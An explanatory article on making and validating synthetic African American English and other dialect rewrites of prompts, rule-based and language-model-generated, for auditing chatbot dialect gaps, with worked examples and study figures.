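# Synthetic dialect and style rewrites as stand-ins for real users' requests: how to make them, check them and judge what they show

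## What a synthetic dialect prompt stands in for

A synthetic dialect prompt is a request to a language model that someone wrote in standard English and a program converted into another dialect. The program may apply grammar rules or may itself be a language model. To test whether a chatbot serves speakers of different dialects equally well, researchers send it both versions and compare the answers. The converted version stands in for the wording a speaker of the dialect would have chosen, which is slow and expensive to collect. Much of this research concerns African American English (AAE), the rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans speak. Some linguists prefer the names African American Vernacular English or African American Language.

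### Dialects and their speakers

Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, define a dialect the same way one would define a language, by its grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation. Whether a variety is called a language or a dialect depends on politics and social standing. Appalachian, Indian, Singaporean and African American English (AAE) are all dialects in this sense. Most test prompts are in Standard American English (SAE), the variety used in formal American writing. SAE is an unusual dialect because linguists argue that it is a construction and not anybody's natural speech.

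Some pronunciation shows up in the spelling of typed text. Harvey and colleagues give the examples of "iont" for "I don't" and "talmbout" for "talking about", both from Twitter.

The grammar of AAE is easier to see. A speaker can leave out a form of *to be*, so that "We are better than before" becomes "We better than before". Two negative words can express a single negation, as in "He don't have no camera". The word *done* before a verb marks a completed action, as in "I done wrote it". These three examples come from *VALUE* (Ziems, Chen and colleagues, 2022), an early set of computer rules for turning SAE into AAE. Habitual *be* is harder to translate into SAE. "He be walking to school" means that he walks to school regularly, whether or not he is walking there now.

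Speakers do not use these features at every opportunity. For *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) took 100 five-turn stretches of conversation from recorded interviews with AAE speakers, and a linguist marked five well-known grammatical features in the transcripts. Of the 100 stretches, 37 contained none of the five. The most common feature, a missing form of *to be*, appeared in 32 of the 500 turns. A stretch without any of the five could still contain other AAE grammar or vocabulary, so 37% is not the share of talk without AAE in it. Usage varies with region, generation and who the speaker is talking to. Speakers may shift towards standard forms with an interviewer they do not know, so De Timmerman and colleagues kept only interviews in which an African American interviewer had a close relationship with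 the speaker.

*Feature density* measures this as the share of places where a feature could occur in which it does occur. A program can raise the density to 100%. Ziems and colleagues say their own synthetic AAE contains the dialect's features in "extremely high concentration".

### One request in two versions

In *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired speakers of African American English (AAE) to reword 1,216 existing test questions. The resulting collection, ReDial, includes an arithmetic problem about a school trip.

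| SAE version | AAE version | Some of the changes |
|---|---|---|
| John is raising money for a school trip. | John been raisin' money fo' a school trip. | *been* for *is*; spelling follows pronunciation |
| He has applied for help from the school, | He done ask the school fo' help, | completive *done*; *ask* for *applied* |
| which has decided to cover half the cost of the trip. | and they decided they gon' be coverin' half the trip cost. | future *gon'*; a new clause in place of *which* |
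| How much money is John missing | How much money John be missin' | *be* for *is*; different word order |
| if he has $50 | if he got $50, | *got* for *has* |
| and the trip costs $300? | and the trip cost $300. | no *-s* on the verb |

The school pays 150 dollars and John has 50, so he is 100 dollars short in both versions. Two versions of one request with the same correct answer are called a *prompt pair*. The rewriter also reworded the instructions above the math problem, which begin "Bet, so here's whatsup" in the AAE version. The guidelines allowed such additions as long as the vital information stayed intact.

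Now suppose that a model answers 100 to the SAE version and 250 to the AAE version, an answer that ignores the school's contribution. This pair counts against the model's handling of AAE. The *dialect gap* is the model's score on all the SAE versions minus its score on the dialect versions of the same prompts. With *n* pairs, of which the model gets *b* right only in SAE and *c* right only in the dialect, it comes to

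gap = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

Pairs that the model gets right twice or wrong twice don't affect the gap. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which Lin and colleagues tested in late 2024, scored 83.2% on the SAE half of ReDial and 71.6% on the AAE half, a gap of 11.6 percentage points, or about 141 pairs net. The gap doesn't show how often the wording changed the outcome. A model that gets 141 pairs right only in SAE and none right only in AAE (*b* = 141, *c* = 0) has the same gap as one with *b* = 241 and *c* = 100, but the wording changes the second model's result in 341 pairs instead of 141.

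### Four kinds of prompt

A tester can obtain AAE prompts in four ways, and they get more expensive as they get closer to life.

The kind that takes the least work is a *rule-based rewrite*. A program parses the SAE sentence and changes the words wherever a rule of AAE grammar could apply. To produce a double negative, for instance, the program in *VALUE* looks for a negated verb with an indefinite noun as its object, such as "a camera". Once someone has written the rule, producing a thousand prompts takes little more work than producing one. Its successor, Multi-VALUE, does the same for many other dialects of English.

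In a *language-model rewrite*, the tester asks a language model to rewrite the prompt in AAE. This also takes little effort, and it produces vocabulary and phrasing that nobody has written rules for. But if language models handle AAE badly, there is reason to doubt the test prompts they write. Harvey and colleagues advise against the method because models exaggerate dialect features, and *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier studies that found grammatical errors and harmful stereotypes in model-written AAE.

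A *speaker rewrite* is an existing prompt that a person who speaks the dialect has reworded. ReDial consists entirely of speaker rewrites, so it does not record how AAE speakers talk to chatbots. John, his 50 dollars and the order of the sentences all come from a mathematics test in SAE. The annotators edited the SAE text, and none of them needed the answer to the problem. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), an audit of six models, likewise groups ReDial with the rule-based and model-written sets because the AAE in all of them derives from SAE.

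A *spontaneous request* is what a person types to a system to get something. The other three stand in for it. It is hard to use in a test because it has no matching SAE version and usually no agreed correct answer. It may also contain less AAE than one would expect because, as Lin and colleagues note, speakers switch to standard English when they use systems that perform poorly on dialect.

Some natural AAE falls outside this list. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* works in the opposite direction, starting from 17,479 AAE tweets and using a language model to write an SAE version of each. The AAE in those pairs is spontaneous, but its writers were addressing other people, not making requests of a machine.

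The request and the dialect can also come from different sources. Harvey and colleagues took questions from two lists that Amazon had published, one of suggested questions and one of questions shoppers had been asking, and used Multi-VALUE to put them into five dialects. They then tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, with both versions. On the product page for a jacket, "is this jacket machine washable?" got the care instructions, while the AAE version, "this here jacket machine washable?", got links to other jackets. The question reflects a realistic need, but a rule produced its dialect wording. In ReDial, people wrote the dialect wording, but the requests came from an examination.

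All four kinds are written text, so they can't reveal the errors a voice assistant may make in its first step, turning AAE speakers' speech into words.

### Three questions to ask of a stand-in

Meaning preservation requires both versions of a pair to ask for the same thing and have the same correct answer. If a rewrite of John's problem let the school cover half of what John had saved, the right answer would become 225 dollars, and a model that gave that answer would be marked wrong despite reading the problem correctly. Such errors happen easily. When Ziems and colleagues automatically built a dictionary of SAE and AAE synonyms from Twitter data, it paired "mom" with "gramps", and they had to remove such entries by hand.

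Whether speakers would use a synthetic sentence depends on more than its grammar, because a grammatical sentence can still be one that nobody would say. Ziems and colleagues had AAE speakers in Atlanta judge their synthetic sentences, and the judges disagreed, mostly about what one can say in which company and much less about grammar. The team therefore asked two separate questions: whether the words and their order made sense, and how the sentence would be received if someone said it in the judge's own community, on a scale from "not very cool" to "cool".

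Even a rewrite by an AAE speaker can be hard to judge. John's shortfall happens once, so the *be* in "How much money John be missin'" does not fit the definition of habitual *be*. It may be a shortened "would be", or the rewriter may have used it because it is a well-known marker of the dialect. A second AAE speaker checked each ReDial rewrite for naturalness, so presumably at least two people found the wording acceptable.

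Predictive validity is how well the gap on synthetic prompts predicts the gap on prompts from dialect speakers. Measuring it requires running both sets on the same models. The speakers' prompts in these comparisons are nearly always rewrites, because rewrites have correct answers to score against. Speaker rewrites, such as those in ReDial, are a better stand-in for spontaneous requests than synthetic prompts are. But a synthetic set that predicts ReDial's results perfectly may still not predict the gap on spontaneous requests.

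A synthetic prompt that succeeds on one question may fail on another. Stilted rewrites could in principle still rank models correctly, and a fluent rewrite may have changed the arithmetic problem it was meant to preserve.

### Four claims, and the evidence each one needs

How much these failings matter depends on what the tester wants to conclude.

Synthetic prompts can support the most modest claim, which is that a weakness exists. The model fails on AAE requests that it handles in SAE, and does so more often than chance would explain. The AAE features may be unrealistically dense, because this claim doesn't cover how often real users would meet the weakness. But both prompts in a pair must mean the same thing, and the AAE must be recognisable. Otherwise the result may only show that the model has trouble with strange English. A small gap on rule-based prompts does not show that a model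 lacks the weakness. Lin and colleagues also inserted AAE features into ReDial's SAE prompts by rule, and four of the five models they tried lost less accuracy on those prompts than on the speaker rewrites.

A buyer choosing between two models wants to know which is worse, so the synthetic gaps can be the wrong size as long as they are in the right order. If rules halved every model's gap, the ranking would stay the same. But the distortion can differ from model to model, as it did in the same experiment. Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, had a larger gap on the rule-based prompts than on the speaker rewrites, where its gap was the smallest of the five models. One such exception can change the ranking, so a claim about order needs several models tested on both kinds of prompt.

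Claims about how large the harm is are the hardest to support, because the size of the gap, the feature density and the mix of requests all have to be right. GPT-4o's results show how much the mix matters. A single set of 240 planning problems, a fifth of ReDial, accounted for 113 of its net loss of 141 pairs. On the other 976 pairs, the gap was just under 3 points. If planning problems were 2% of what people ask and nothing else changed, the overall gap would fall from 11.6 points to below 4. Deciding which figure is nearer the truth requires knowing what AAE speakers actually request, how they word it and how much a wrong answer harms them. Improving the dialect in the prompts can't settle it. This is a question of *ecological validity*, meaning how far a test's findings carry over to actual use.

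Finally, a developer repairing a model may want to know which dialect feature causes the trouble. The prompts that are easiest to make are better for this, because a program can add double negatives to a thousand SAE prompts and change nothing else. Any change in the score must then come from the double negatives. The AAE version of John's problem differs from the original in spelling, verb forms, vocabulary and word order all at once, so any of these could have caused a wrong answer.

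It is also hard to tell which feature causes an effect in natural text. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* sorted its tweets by the features they contained and found that, in all six models, the preference for SAE continuations was strongest in tweets with clause-level constructions, especially double negatives. Double negatives may not be the cause, though, because tweets that contain them may also differ in other ways, such as length or subject. Preferring an SAE continuation is also a different failing from getting a sum wrong. Confirming the cause would require changing only the negatives, which a rule can do. But a rule can only test a feature that someone has listed, and Lin and colleagues found that the standard lists lacked some of the wording most closely tied to GPT-4o's losses, such as "wrap it up" for "encode the answer".

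## Rewriting prompts by grammatical rule

Writing rules for a dialect requires a list of its features. For *VALUE*, Ziems and colleagues chose 11 features of AAE from the linguistic literature, all of which linguists had found across regions and generations. Its successor, *Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022), starts from a much longer list, the Electronic World Atlas of Varieties of English (eWAVE). In this public database, more than 80 linguists rated how common each of 235 grammatical features is in more than 70 varieties of English. *Multi-VALUE* turns 189 of these features into code, enough to cover at least 80% of the recorded features of each of 50 dialects. eWAVE splits AAE into urban, rural and earlier varieties, and *Multi-VALUE* has rules for 118 features of the urban variety, about 84% of those the atlas records for it.

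Some of the missing features need information that an SAE sentence doesn't contain. Some varieties, for instance, have separate pronouns for groups of two, three or more people, and a program can't determine from "they" how many people there are. Similarly, "She is late" can describe this morning or every morning, and habitual *be* would fit only the second. None of the 26 tense and aspect rules in *Multi-VALUE* produces habitual *be*, so the synthetic AAE lacks one of the dialect's best-known features. *VALUE* has no rule for it either, and the AAE speakers who checked its output pointed out sentences where habitual *be* belonged.

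### From a sentence to its rewrite

Both tools begin by parsing the text with spaCy, an open-source program. Parsing labels each word's part of speech and links related words, such as a verb and its subject or object. Each rule describes a pattern of these labels and links, and the tool can make the rule's change wherever the parsed sentence matches the pattern. It works through the dialect's rules one after another.

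The "give" passive of Colloquial Singapore English shows the steps well because it rearranges the whole sentence. Take "John was scolded by his boss". spaCy labels "scolded" as a past participle and the main verb, "John" as the subject of a passive, and "his boss" as the one who does the scolding. The rule then builds a new sentence:

1. It starts with the passive subject, "John".
2. It adds the verb "give".
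3. It adds the person who did the action, "his boss".
4. It ends with the main verb in its base form, "scold".

The result is "John give his boss scold", in which the boss still does the scolding. The rule would leave "John was scolded" unchanged, because it applies only when the sentence includes the person doing the scolding.

Whether Multi-VALUE makes a change that a sentence allows depends on eWAVE's rating of the feature in the chosen dialect.

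| eWAVE rating | Probability of the change |
|---|---|
| Pervasive or obligatory | 100% |
| Neither pervasive nor rare | 60% |
| Rare | 30% |
| Absent, or no information | 0% |

The "give" passive is pervasive in Colloquial Singapore English, so the sentence about John always changes in that dialect. The passive is rare in Philippine English, where the sentence changes about three times in ten, and absent from AAE, where the sentence never changes.

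The double negative occurs in AAE, and *VALUE* gives the conditions in detail. In "He doesn't have a camera", the program finds the negation "n't" and follows the links to the verb "have" and its object, "camera". It then replaces "a" with "no", and another rule turns "doesn't" into "don't", giving "He don't have no camera". The object has to be indefinite, so "He doesn't have the camera" should stay the same, because "no camera" would no longer refer to a particular one. The rule also skips names, personal pronouns and objects that are already negative, such as "nothing".

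To drop a form of *to be*, the program looks for an "is" or "are" that isn't negated and checks whether SAE speakers could contract it. They can shorten "She is at home" to "She's at home", so the AAE version can be "She at home". But they don't shorten "I know where she is" to "I know where she's", and AAE speakers keep the verb there too. This contraction test comes from decades of research on AAE.

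*VALUE* applies its rules wherever it can, because it was designed to strain models as much as possible. Multi-VALUE's percentages let a tester vary the feature density, running the same prompts at 30%, 60% and 100% to see whether the dialect gap grows with it. A gap that appears only at 100% is weak evidence about how models handle lighter AAE.

The share of prompts that change depends on the sentences as well as the setting. Ziems and colleagues ran the tool on 7,983 questions from CoQA, a collection of conversational questions about short passages. The Indian English rules changed 85.4% of them, and the Chicano English rules changed 21.6%. When prompts are separate, an unchanged prompt adds only random variation in the model's answers to the gap. If a model lost 10 points on the changed fifth, its gap on the whole Chicano English set would be about 2 points. Testers should therefore also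 report the share of prompts that changed and the gap on those prompts.

### What speakers made of the rules

To check the rules, Ziems and colleagues recruited 72 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. A grammar quiz of about nine questions tested whether each person used the dialect they had named. They then judged about 19,000 pairs, each made up of an SAE sentence and its rewrite in the judge's own dialect. Three people marked any changes in each pair that sounded ungrammatical, and a majority vote decided whether a change counted as ungrammatical.

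Of the 189 rules, 92 occurred in enough sentences to get a score, and the other 97 have none. Judges accepted the changes at least 81% of the time for every scored rule, and more than 95% of the time for 74 of them. That is a good result for code that has to handle arbitrary text.

The check is much weaker for AAE. The judges included 29 speakers of Chicano English, 11 of Indian English and one of Urban African American English. One speaker can't form a majority of three judges, yet *Multi-VALUE* counts 79 of the 118 urban AAE rules as validated, so most of the evidence for them must come from speakers of other dialects that share the features. A Chicano English speaker's judgment of "That ain't fair" is useful, but it doesn't establish how an AAE speaker would use "ain't".

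*VALUE* partly fills this gap. It had AAE speakers in Atlanta assess 2,556 pairs, with three judges for each pair. The table compares the two checks for some features of AAE.

| Feature | Example of output | Multi-VALUE, majority | VALUE, majority | VALUE, all three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double negative | I don't want no help. | 92.9% | 95.9% | 73.6% |
| No *-s* on the verb | He speak English. | 94.9% | 97.1% | 82.3% |
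| *It* for *there* | It's some milk in the fridge. | 87.5% | 91.4% | 57.9% |
| Missing *to be* before an adjective | She smart. | no score | 96.6% | 77.4% |
| Completive *done* | Sharon done read the whole book. | no score | 95.4% | 72.7% |
| Future *gon'* | He gon' come with us. | no score | 95.4% | 78.7% |

Some of the *VALUE* figures pool related changes. For example, the figure for missing *to be* includes other dropped auxiliary verbs. The two tools also have separate code, so a score for one may not apply to the other. The gap between the last two columns still matters. Two out of three judges accepted nearly everything, but at least one AAE speaker objected to about a quarter of the double negatives. Agreement among the judges was only 0.26, on a measure where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

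Some of these objections weren't about grammar. Many of the sentences came from news articles, and some judges weren't used to seeing AAE in a newspaper. Others disliked the spelling "dey" for "there are", which the team had taken from a linguistics textbook. The program chose between "dey" and "it" at random, so this dislike may help explain why the judges agreed least about that rule.

### Why good rules make bad sentences

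A prompt often receives several edits, and one bad edit can spoil it. If each edit is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, a prompt with five edits has about a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of being entirely right. Nearly a quarter of such prompts would contain a mistake, even though every rule had passed its check.

Of the CoQA questions that Multi-VALUE had changed, speakers found 82.7% acceptable as a whole in Chicano English and 66.1% in Indian English. Ziems and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the higher density of dialect features in Indian English.

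The density of edits probably can't explain the 66% on its own. At 95% per edit, a question would need about eight edits to fall that low, and most of the scored Indian English rules did better than 95%. CoQA questions are often only a few words long, which leaves little room for eight edits. Either the judges were stricter about whole questions than a majority vote on single edits suggests, or the edits interfere with each other.

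The screen that the Mechanical Turk workers used shows an example of the second, in which "What was it called?" has become "What-all have been it called?" Two rules appear to have produced this change. One adds *-all* to question words, as in "Who-all came?", and the other replaces the simple past with the perfect, as in "We've been there last year". Judges accepted these rules 99.7% and 99.9% of the time, respectively. But here the perfect rule has replaced "was" with "have been" without moving "been" after "it", so the result is hardly grammatical in any variety of English.

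Single rules also go wrong in places their writers didn't foresee. *VALUE* turned "I don't really care for snow peas" into a sentence about "snow no peas", because it treated "peas" as a noun of its own. Other errors that Ziems and colleagues found include:

- **Names and idioms.** Removing the possessive *'s* makes sense in "my cousin's bike" but not in the brand name Reese's Pieces.
- **Negation.** "A problem which has not been solved" became "which done not been solved".
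- **Questions.** Some judges rejected "is it a place?" for "is there a place?", although they accepted the same change in statements.
- **Parsing errors.** If spaCy mistakes a noun for a verb, the program may change its ending.

A few errors also change the meaning of the request. For example, dropping the *'s* from "someone's deleted Instagram account" makes it read as if the account's owner deleted it.

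Parsing errors matter especially for tests of chatbots. Ziems and colleagues noticed that hesitations and broken-off sentences in their source texts made the parser less reliable. Requests to chatbots also contain typos and fragments, so the parser may well make more errors on real requests than on edited prose.

When a model fails on "What-all have been it called?", the failure counts towards the dialect gap even though no speaker would write the question. To measure how much such sentences affect the gap, a tester can have speakers read a random sample of whole prompts, then recalculate the gap on the ones they accept. The rules' published accuracy can't replace this check, because it comes from other sentences and, in Multi-VALUE's case, largely from other dialects. Ziems and colleagues collected text that speakers had checked, which let them compare models' scores on the synthetic and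 corrected versions. For VALUE, AAE speakers either confirmed a synthetic sentence or supplied their own wording, across seven language tasks. For Multi-VALUE, speakers corrected the Chicano and Indian English versions of questions from CoQA, but the team made no corrected AAE version.

### What the rules leave out

eWAVE is a catalogue of grammar, so Multi-VALUE leaves vocabulary alone. A rewritten request for "money" still asks for money and never for "paper". Ziems and colleagues chose this limit because words don't follow general rules the way verb endings do, and many dialects lack the large collections of text from which one could learn them.

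*VALUE* did include word substitutions. Its dictionary, drawn from Twitter data, held 1,988 pairs after the team weeded it, and the program replaced every listed word with one of its AAE counterparts, chosen at random. This adds variety but does not account for context. For example, "It was the right church" became "It was the rite church", where "rite" could be misread as a religious ceremony.

The rules also leave out most conversational habits. Of the 189 rules in Multi-VALUE, only two concern discourse, and both insert the word *like*. No rule adds a greeting, a joke or background to the request, or changes how directly the writer asks for something. The rewritten prompt is therefore organized the same way as the SAE original.

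Spelling is a subtler problem because linguists collected most of the evidence in eWAVE through interviews and had to decide how to write down what they heard. Speakers may spell the same words differently, as the objections to "dey" show, and may use different grammar when they type than when they speak. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025), which used Multi-VALUE to rewrite test questions, lists as a limitation its assumption that spoken grammar carries over unchanged into written questions.

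The fixed probabilities are a poor model of how any one person talks. eWAVE's ratings describe how common a feature is in a variety as a whole, and the 60% assigned to the middle rating is a rule of thumb, not a measured rate of how often speakers use the feature where they could. Features also tend to rise and fall together, since someone who uses a lot of AAE grammar with friends may use very little in a message to a bank.

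Drawing each feature independently can't reproduce this. Suppose a prompt offers one opportunity for each of five features, and the tool uses each with a probability of 60%. The chance that it uses none of them is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. In the recorded conversations described earlier, 37 of 100 stretches of AAE speakers' talk contained none of five well-known features. The comparison is rough because some of those stretches may have offered no opportunity for the features. But it suggests that the tool produces far too few prompts with little or no dialect grammar, and it may also produce too few with a great deal. Choosing a high or low density for each prompt before drawing the individual features would come closer to how people vary.

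A grammatical rewrite can also change how the speaker comes across. In one sentence, *VALUE* turned "who had cut her off" into "done cut her off". An annotator in Atlanta accepted the grammar but said a person would put it this way if they were getting mad while telling the story. The SAE original doesn't convey that anger. This hardly matters for an arithmetic problem, but it could affect a test of whether a chatbot answers AAE speakers as politely as it answers others.

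Ziems and colleagues themselves warn that the density of features "may appear exaggerated", that synthetic text doesn't capture how speakers adapt to a situation, and that developers should test any product for the public on real dialect data. They repeated the last warning with Multi-VALUE. Users of either tool must agree not to use it for mockery or impersonation, both reasonable worries about a program that turns any text into imitation AAE.

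### What the rules are good for

Rule-based rewrites are still the best choice for some purposes, especially tracing wrong answers to a single feature. Ziems and colleagues tested RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. They took pairs the model had got right, added one AAE feature to the second sentence and counted the new errors. Double negatives caused errors in 6.9% of 625 pairs, and uninflected verbs in 2.9% of 1,526. Putting a negated verb first, as in "Can't nobody hear you", had the highest error rate, 9.1%, but this was one error in 11 pairs.

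These rates leave out the pairs in which the AAE feature turned a wrong answer into a right one, so they don't measure dialect gaps. A random change to the wording would also produce some new errors. The rates can suggest which features to look at first, and the double negative is a better candidate than the inverted one because there are enough examples of it. RoBERTa is also far weaker than today's chatbots, so the rates aren't evidence about current models.

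Applying rules one at a time can also help improve how a model handles dialect. *DADA* (Liu, Held and Yang, 2023) applied each of Multi-VALUE's rules separately to a set of training examples and kept only the examples that changed. It used the resulting datasets, one per feature, to train nearly 200 small add-on modules for a language model. An additional layer learned to combine the modules according to the features in a sentence. Accuracy rose on synthetic versions of all five dialects tested. The gain may differ on text by real speakers, since rules generated both the training and the test sentences. But it would be hard to get human writers to produce 200 datasets that each differ from the original in a single feature.

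Rules are repeatable as well as cheap. Two testers with the same prompts, software versions and random seed (the number that fixes the program's random choices) should get identical rewrites. The versions matter because a newer parser can label a sentence differently and so change which rules apply. Anyone who doubts a result can also read the rule that produced it. For reasons like these, Harvey and colleagues recommend tools built and validated for dialect conversion, such as Multi-VALUE, although they add that it isn't perfect.

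### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Researchers were still using Multi-VALUE in 2025, but newer tools have kept its source, eWAVE, and replaced its hand-written code. *Trans-EnV* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) objects that rules take a lot of work to write and miss word choice and the finer points of conversation. It gives a language model written instructions for each eWAVE feature. The model decides whether the feature can occur in the sentence and, if so, makes the change. Another model then checks that the meaning is unchanged. For its 18 dialects, *Trans-EnV* uses only features with eWAVE's highest rating, so it doesn't include features at random with a 60% or 30% chance, as Multi-VALUE does. Across these dialects and several learners' varieties, a test question received about two changes on average.

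Using a language model for the rewriting removes the need for a parser, but it doesn't fix mistakes in the atlas or in how people use it. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) kept the scale of 100%, 60%, 30% and 0% and asked linguists and native speakers to rate the eWAVE features again. For dialects that eWAVE already covered, the new ratings matched the old ones for only 34% of features on average, from 18% in Indian English to 42% in Australian English. About two thirds of the features would therefore get a different probability. Some of this may be ordinary disagreement on a four-point scale, especially as only one linguist rated Australian English. Even so, the agreement is poor for ratings used to set how often a program changes a sentence.

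Some eWAVE entries are also too broad to serve as instructions. One records that a dialect has a plural form of *you*, which could be "y'all", "youse" or "you guys", but the dialect's speakers may use only one of these. Irish judges rejected the "thou" in a Trans-EnV rewrite as archaic. Oh and colleagues also found, as the CoQA questions had already suggested, that applying many rules to a sentence at once makes it awkward and disjointed, even if each rule is valid on its own.

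DialectLLM makes fewer grammatical changes and adds dialect vocabulary and spelling. Native speakers preferred its rewrites to Trans-EnV's about 99% of the time. The comparison didn't include Multi-VALUE, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from better ratings and how much from the added vocabulary and spelling. DialectLLM also doesn't help directly with AAE, because it covers nine national varieties, from Australian to Scottish English, and its annotators didn't re-rate the eWAVE features that Multi-VALUE uses for AAE.

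## Rewriting prompts with a language model

*Trans-EnV* and *DialectLLM* have a language model apply a list of dialect features. Other testers just ask the model to rewrite the prompt in AAE, which lets it choose features based on context. If a boy in the prompt walks to school every morning, the model may use habitual *be*, which the rule-based tools never produce.

### From an instruction to a test set

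An instruction names the dialect and asks the model to rewrite the text in it while keeping the content the same. Most testers add a few examples. In *AAVENUE*, Gupta, Yurtseven and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini some Standard American English sentences with African American English versions that speakers had approved, then had it rewrite five established language tests. In *EnDive*, Gupta, Cheung and colleagues (2025) used the larger GPT-4o to rewrite twelve tests in five dialects, with three examples per dialect from the eWAVE database of English varieties.

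Some testers also give the model a list of the features they want. Oh and colleagues found that even strong models revert to Standard American English grammar when asked for dialect grammar, so they had the model make one grammatical change at a time. Models handled vocabulary and spelling better, but they sometimes mixed up dialects. For example, one used "aubergine" when writing as an Australian, though Australians say "eggplant".

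The examples need checking as well, because the model copies their mistakes. In *Trans-EnV*, GPT-4 wrote the guidelines for each feature. Its example of using the perfect for the simple past changed "She visited the museum yesterday" to "She has visited the museum", accidentally dropping "yesterday". Oh and colleagues found that models following this guideline also dropped other time expressions, turning "It rained on Monday" into "It has rained".

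Testers usually filter the rewrites automatically after generation, and the choice of filter affects the dialect gap. In *EnDive*, Gupta and colleagues removed rewrites that were too similar to the original, using BLEU, a score for how many word sequences two texts share. For AAE, this removed 16% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 84% of HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. The gap measured after filtering therefore describes only heavily rewritten prompts. As with rule-based rewrites, including nearly unchanged prompts dilutes the gap, so a 10-point gap on the remaining HumanEval prompts would be about 1.6 points on the full set if the removed prompts showed no gap.

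A second kind of filter uses another model to check whether the rewrite kept the original meaning. For *Trans-EnV*, Lee and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.3 as the checker and had people review 200 changes it had accepted and 200 it had rejected. About one in six of the accepted changes had altered the meaning. Wrongly rejecting a change would be more worrying in a dialect test, because a checker that misreads genuine dialect would discard the prompts the test needs. Such errors seem to have been rare, since the reported figures imply that only about 5 of the 200 rejected changes had kept the meaning. But the paper doesn't describe the reviewers as dialect speakers, so they may have misread some of the same sentences.

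Finally, speakers of the dialect rate a sample of the rewrites.

### Turning 2,850 exam questions into AAE

Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) took most of these steps in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*. They used 50 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and 1,333 logic questions from BIG-Bench Hard. GPT-4 Turbo first reworded the exam questions as if a user were asking them. A language model, which the paper doesn't clearly identify, then rewrote the questions in African American English (AAE).

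Zhou and colleagues' conversion prompt listed eleven features of AAE, most of them from *VALUE*, each with an SAE sentence and its AAE version. They told the model to give a natural and realistic result and nothing else. They wanted written AAE, so they left out spellings such as "dat" for "that", which they thought *AAVENUE*'s method overused. One of their examples is doubtful because it turns "he is in his house" into the habitual "he be in his house", although nothing in the original sentence suggests a habit. A model that follows this example closely could replace any "is" with "be".

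To check their prompt, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 write 100 SAE sentences, then converted each one with both their prompt and *AAVENUE*'s. Twelve AAE speakers compared the results, with three judging each sentence. They preferred the version from Zhou and colleagues' prompt 74% to 79% of the time on questions about fluency, coherence, understandability and overall quality. Three other speakers rated 25 sentences for realism and gave Zhou and colleagues' prompt 7.97 out of 10, compared with 7.62 for *AAVENUE*'s.

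None of these speakers rated the exam questions. To check those, the team had GPT-4 Turbo translate 100 converted questions back into SAE. Two people and GPT-4 Turbo compared the results with the originals and judged that 93.7% had kept their meaning. One that hadn't was a computing question, "Which of the following statements about a remote procedure call is true?" The AAE version replaced "is true" with "hold weight", which GPT-4 Turbo translated back as "is significant". In the same question, a procedure written in a different programming language became one "made in a foreign language".

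All seven models Zhou and colleagues tested did worse on the AAE versions. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest of them, and the average gap across all seven.

| Questions | GPT-4 Turbo, SAE | GPT-4 Turbo, AAE | Gap, in points | Average gap of seven models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and mathematics | 82.1% | 74.5% | 7.6 | 7.3 |
| Social science | 85.3% | 71.1% | 14.2 | 11.0 |
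| Humanities | 80.4% | 68.7% | 11.7 | 10.3 |
| Logic | 63.8% | 62.0% | 1.8 | 3.8 |

The models had to explain their answers in SAE whether the question was in SAE or AAE. Their explanations were still simpler when the question was in AAE, by 5 to 11 points on a 100-point readability scale. GPT-4 Turbo's explanations were at roughly college level for SAE questions and close to the level of the last year of high school for AAE questions.

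Part of the accuracy gap could come from questions whose meaning changed in rewriting. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell by 10.7 points across all the MMLU questions. If rewriting changed the meaning of 6.3% of them, and the model answered every one of those correctly in the original but incorrectly in AAE, about 4 points of the gap would still be unexplained. The true share of changed questions could be higher, because GPT-4 Turbo may have repaired some damaged questions when it translated them back.

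A further experiment gives better evidence that the wording itself lowered accuracy. Zhou and colleagues added an instruction that described the model as an experienced teacher and asked it to recognise different varieties of English. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on the AAE questions rose from 71.8% to 78.8%, while its SAE accuracy rose by only about a point. An instruction can't restore information that a rewrite has lost, so the questions the model newly got right must have been answerable all along. More than half of the original gap therefore seems to come from how the model handled the questions.

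### How models write AAE compared with people

The speakers in that study compared two kinds of model-written AAE, whereas *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, by Deja Dunlap and Thomas McCoy, compares models' AAE with people's. Dunlap and McCoy counted seven grammatical features in 272 interviews with AAE speakers and in about 110,000 tweets whose vocabulary suggested AAE. They then asked each of three models from 2024 (Llama 3, Gemma 2 and GPT-4o-mini) to produce 1,000 interviews and 187,500 tweets in the same style.

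The table shows how often four of the features occurred, per 10,000 sentences.

| Feature | Interviews: people | Llama 3 | GPT-4o-mini | Tweets: people | Llama 3 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual *be* | 30 | 14 | 11 | 44 | 4 | 88 |
| *Ain't* | 85 | 159 | 1 | 242 | 881 | 116 |
| Double negative | 515 | 231 | 23 | 250 | 267 | 205 |
| Missing *to be* | 355 | 291 | 633 | 255 | 254 | 255 |

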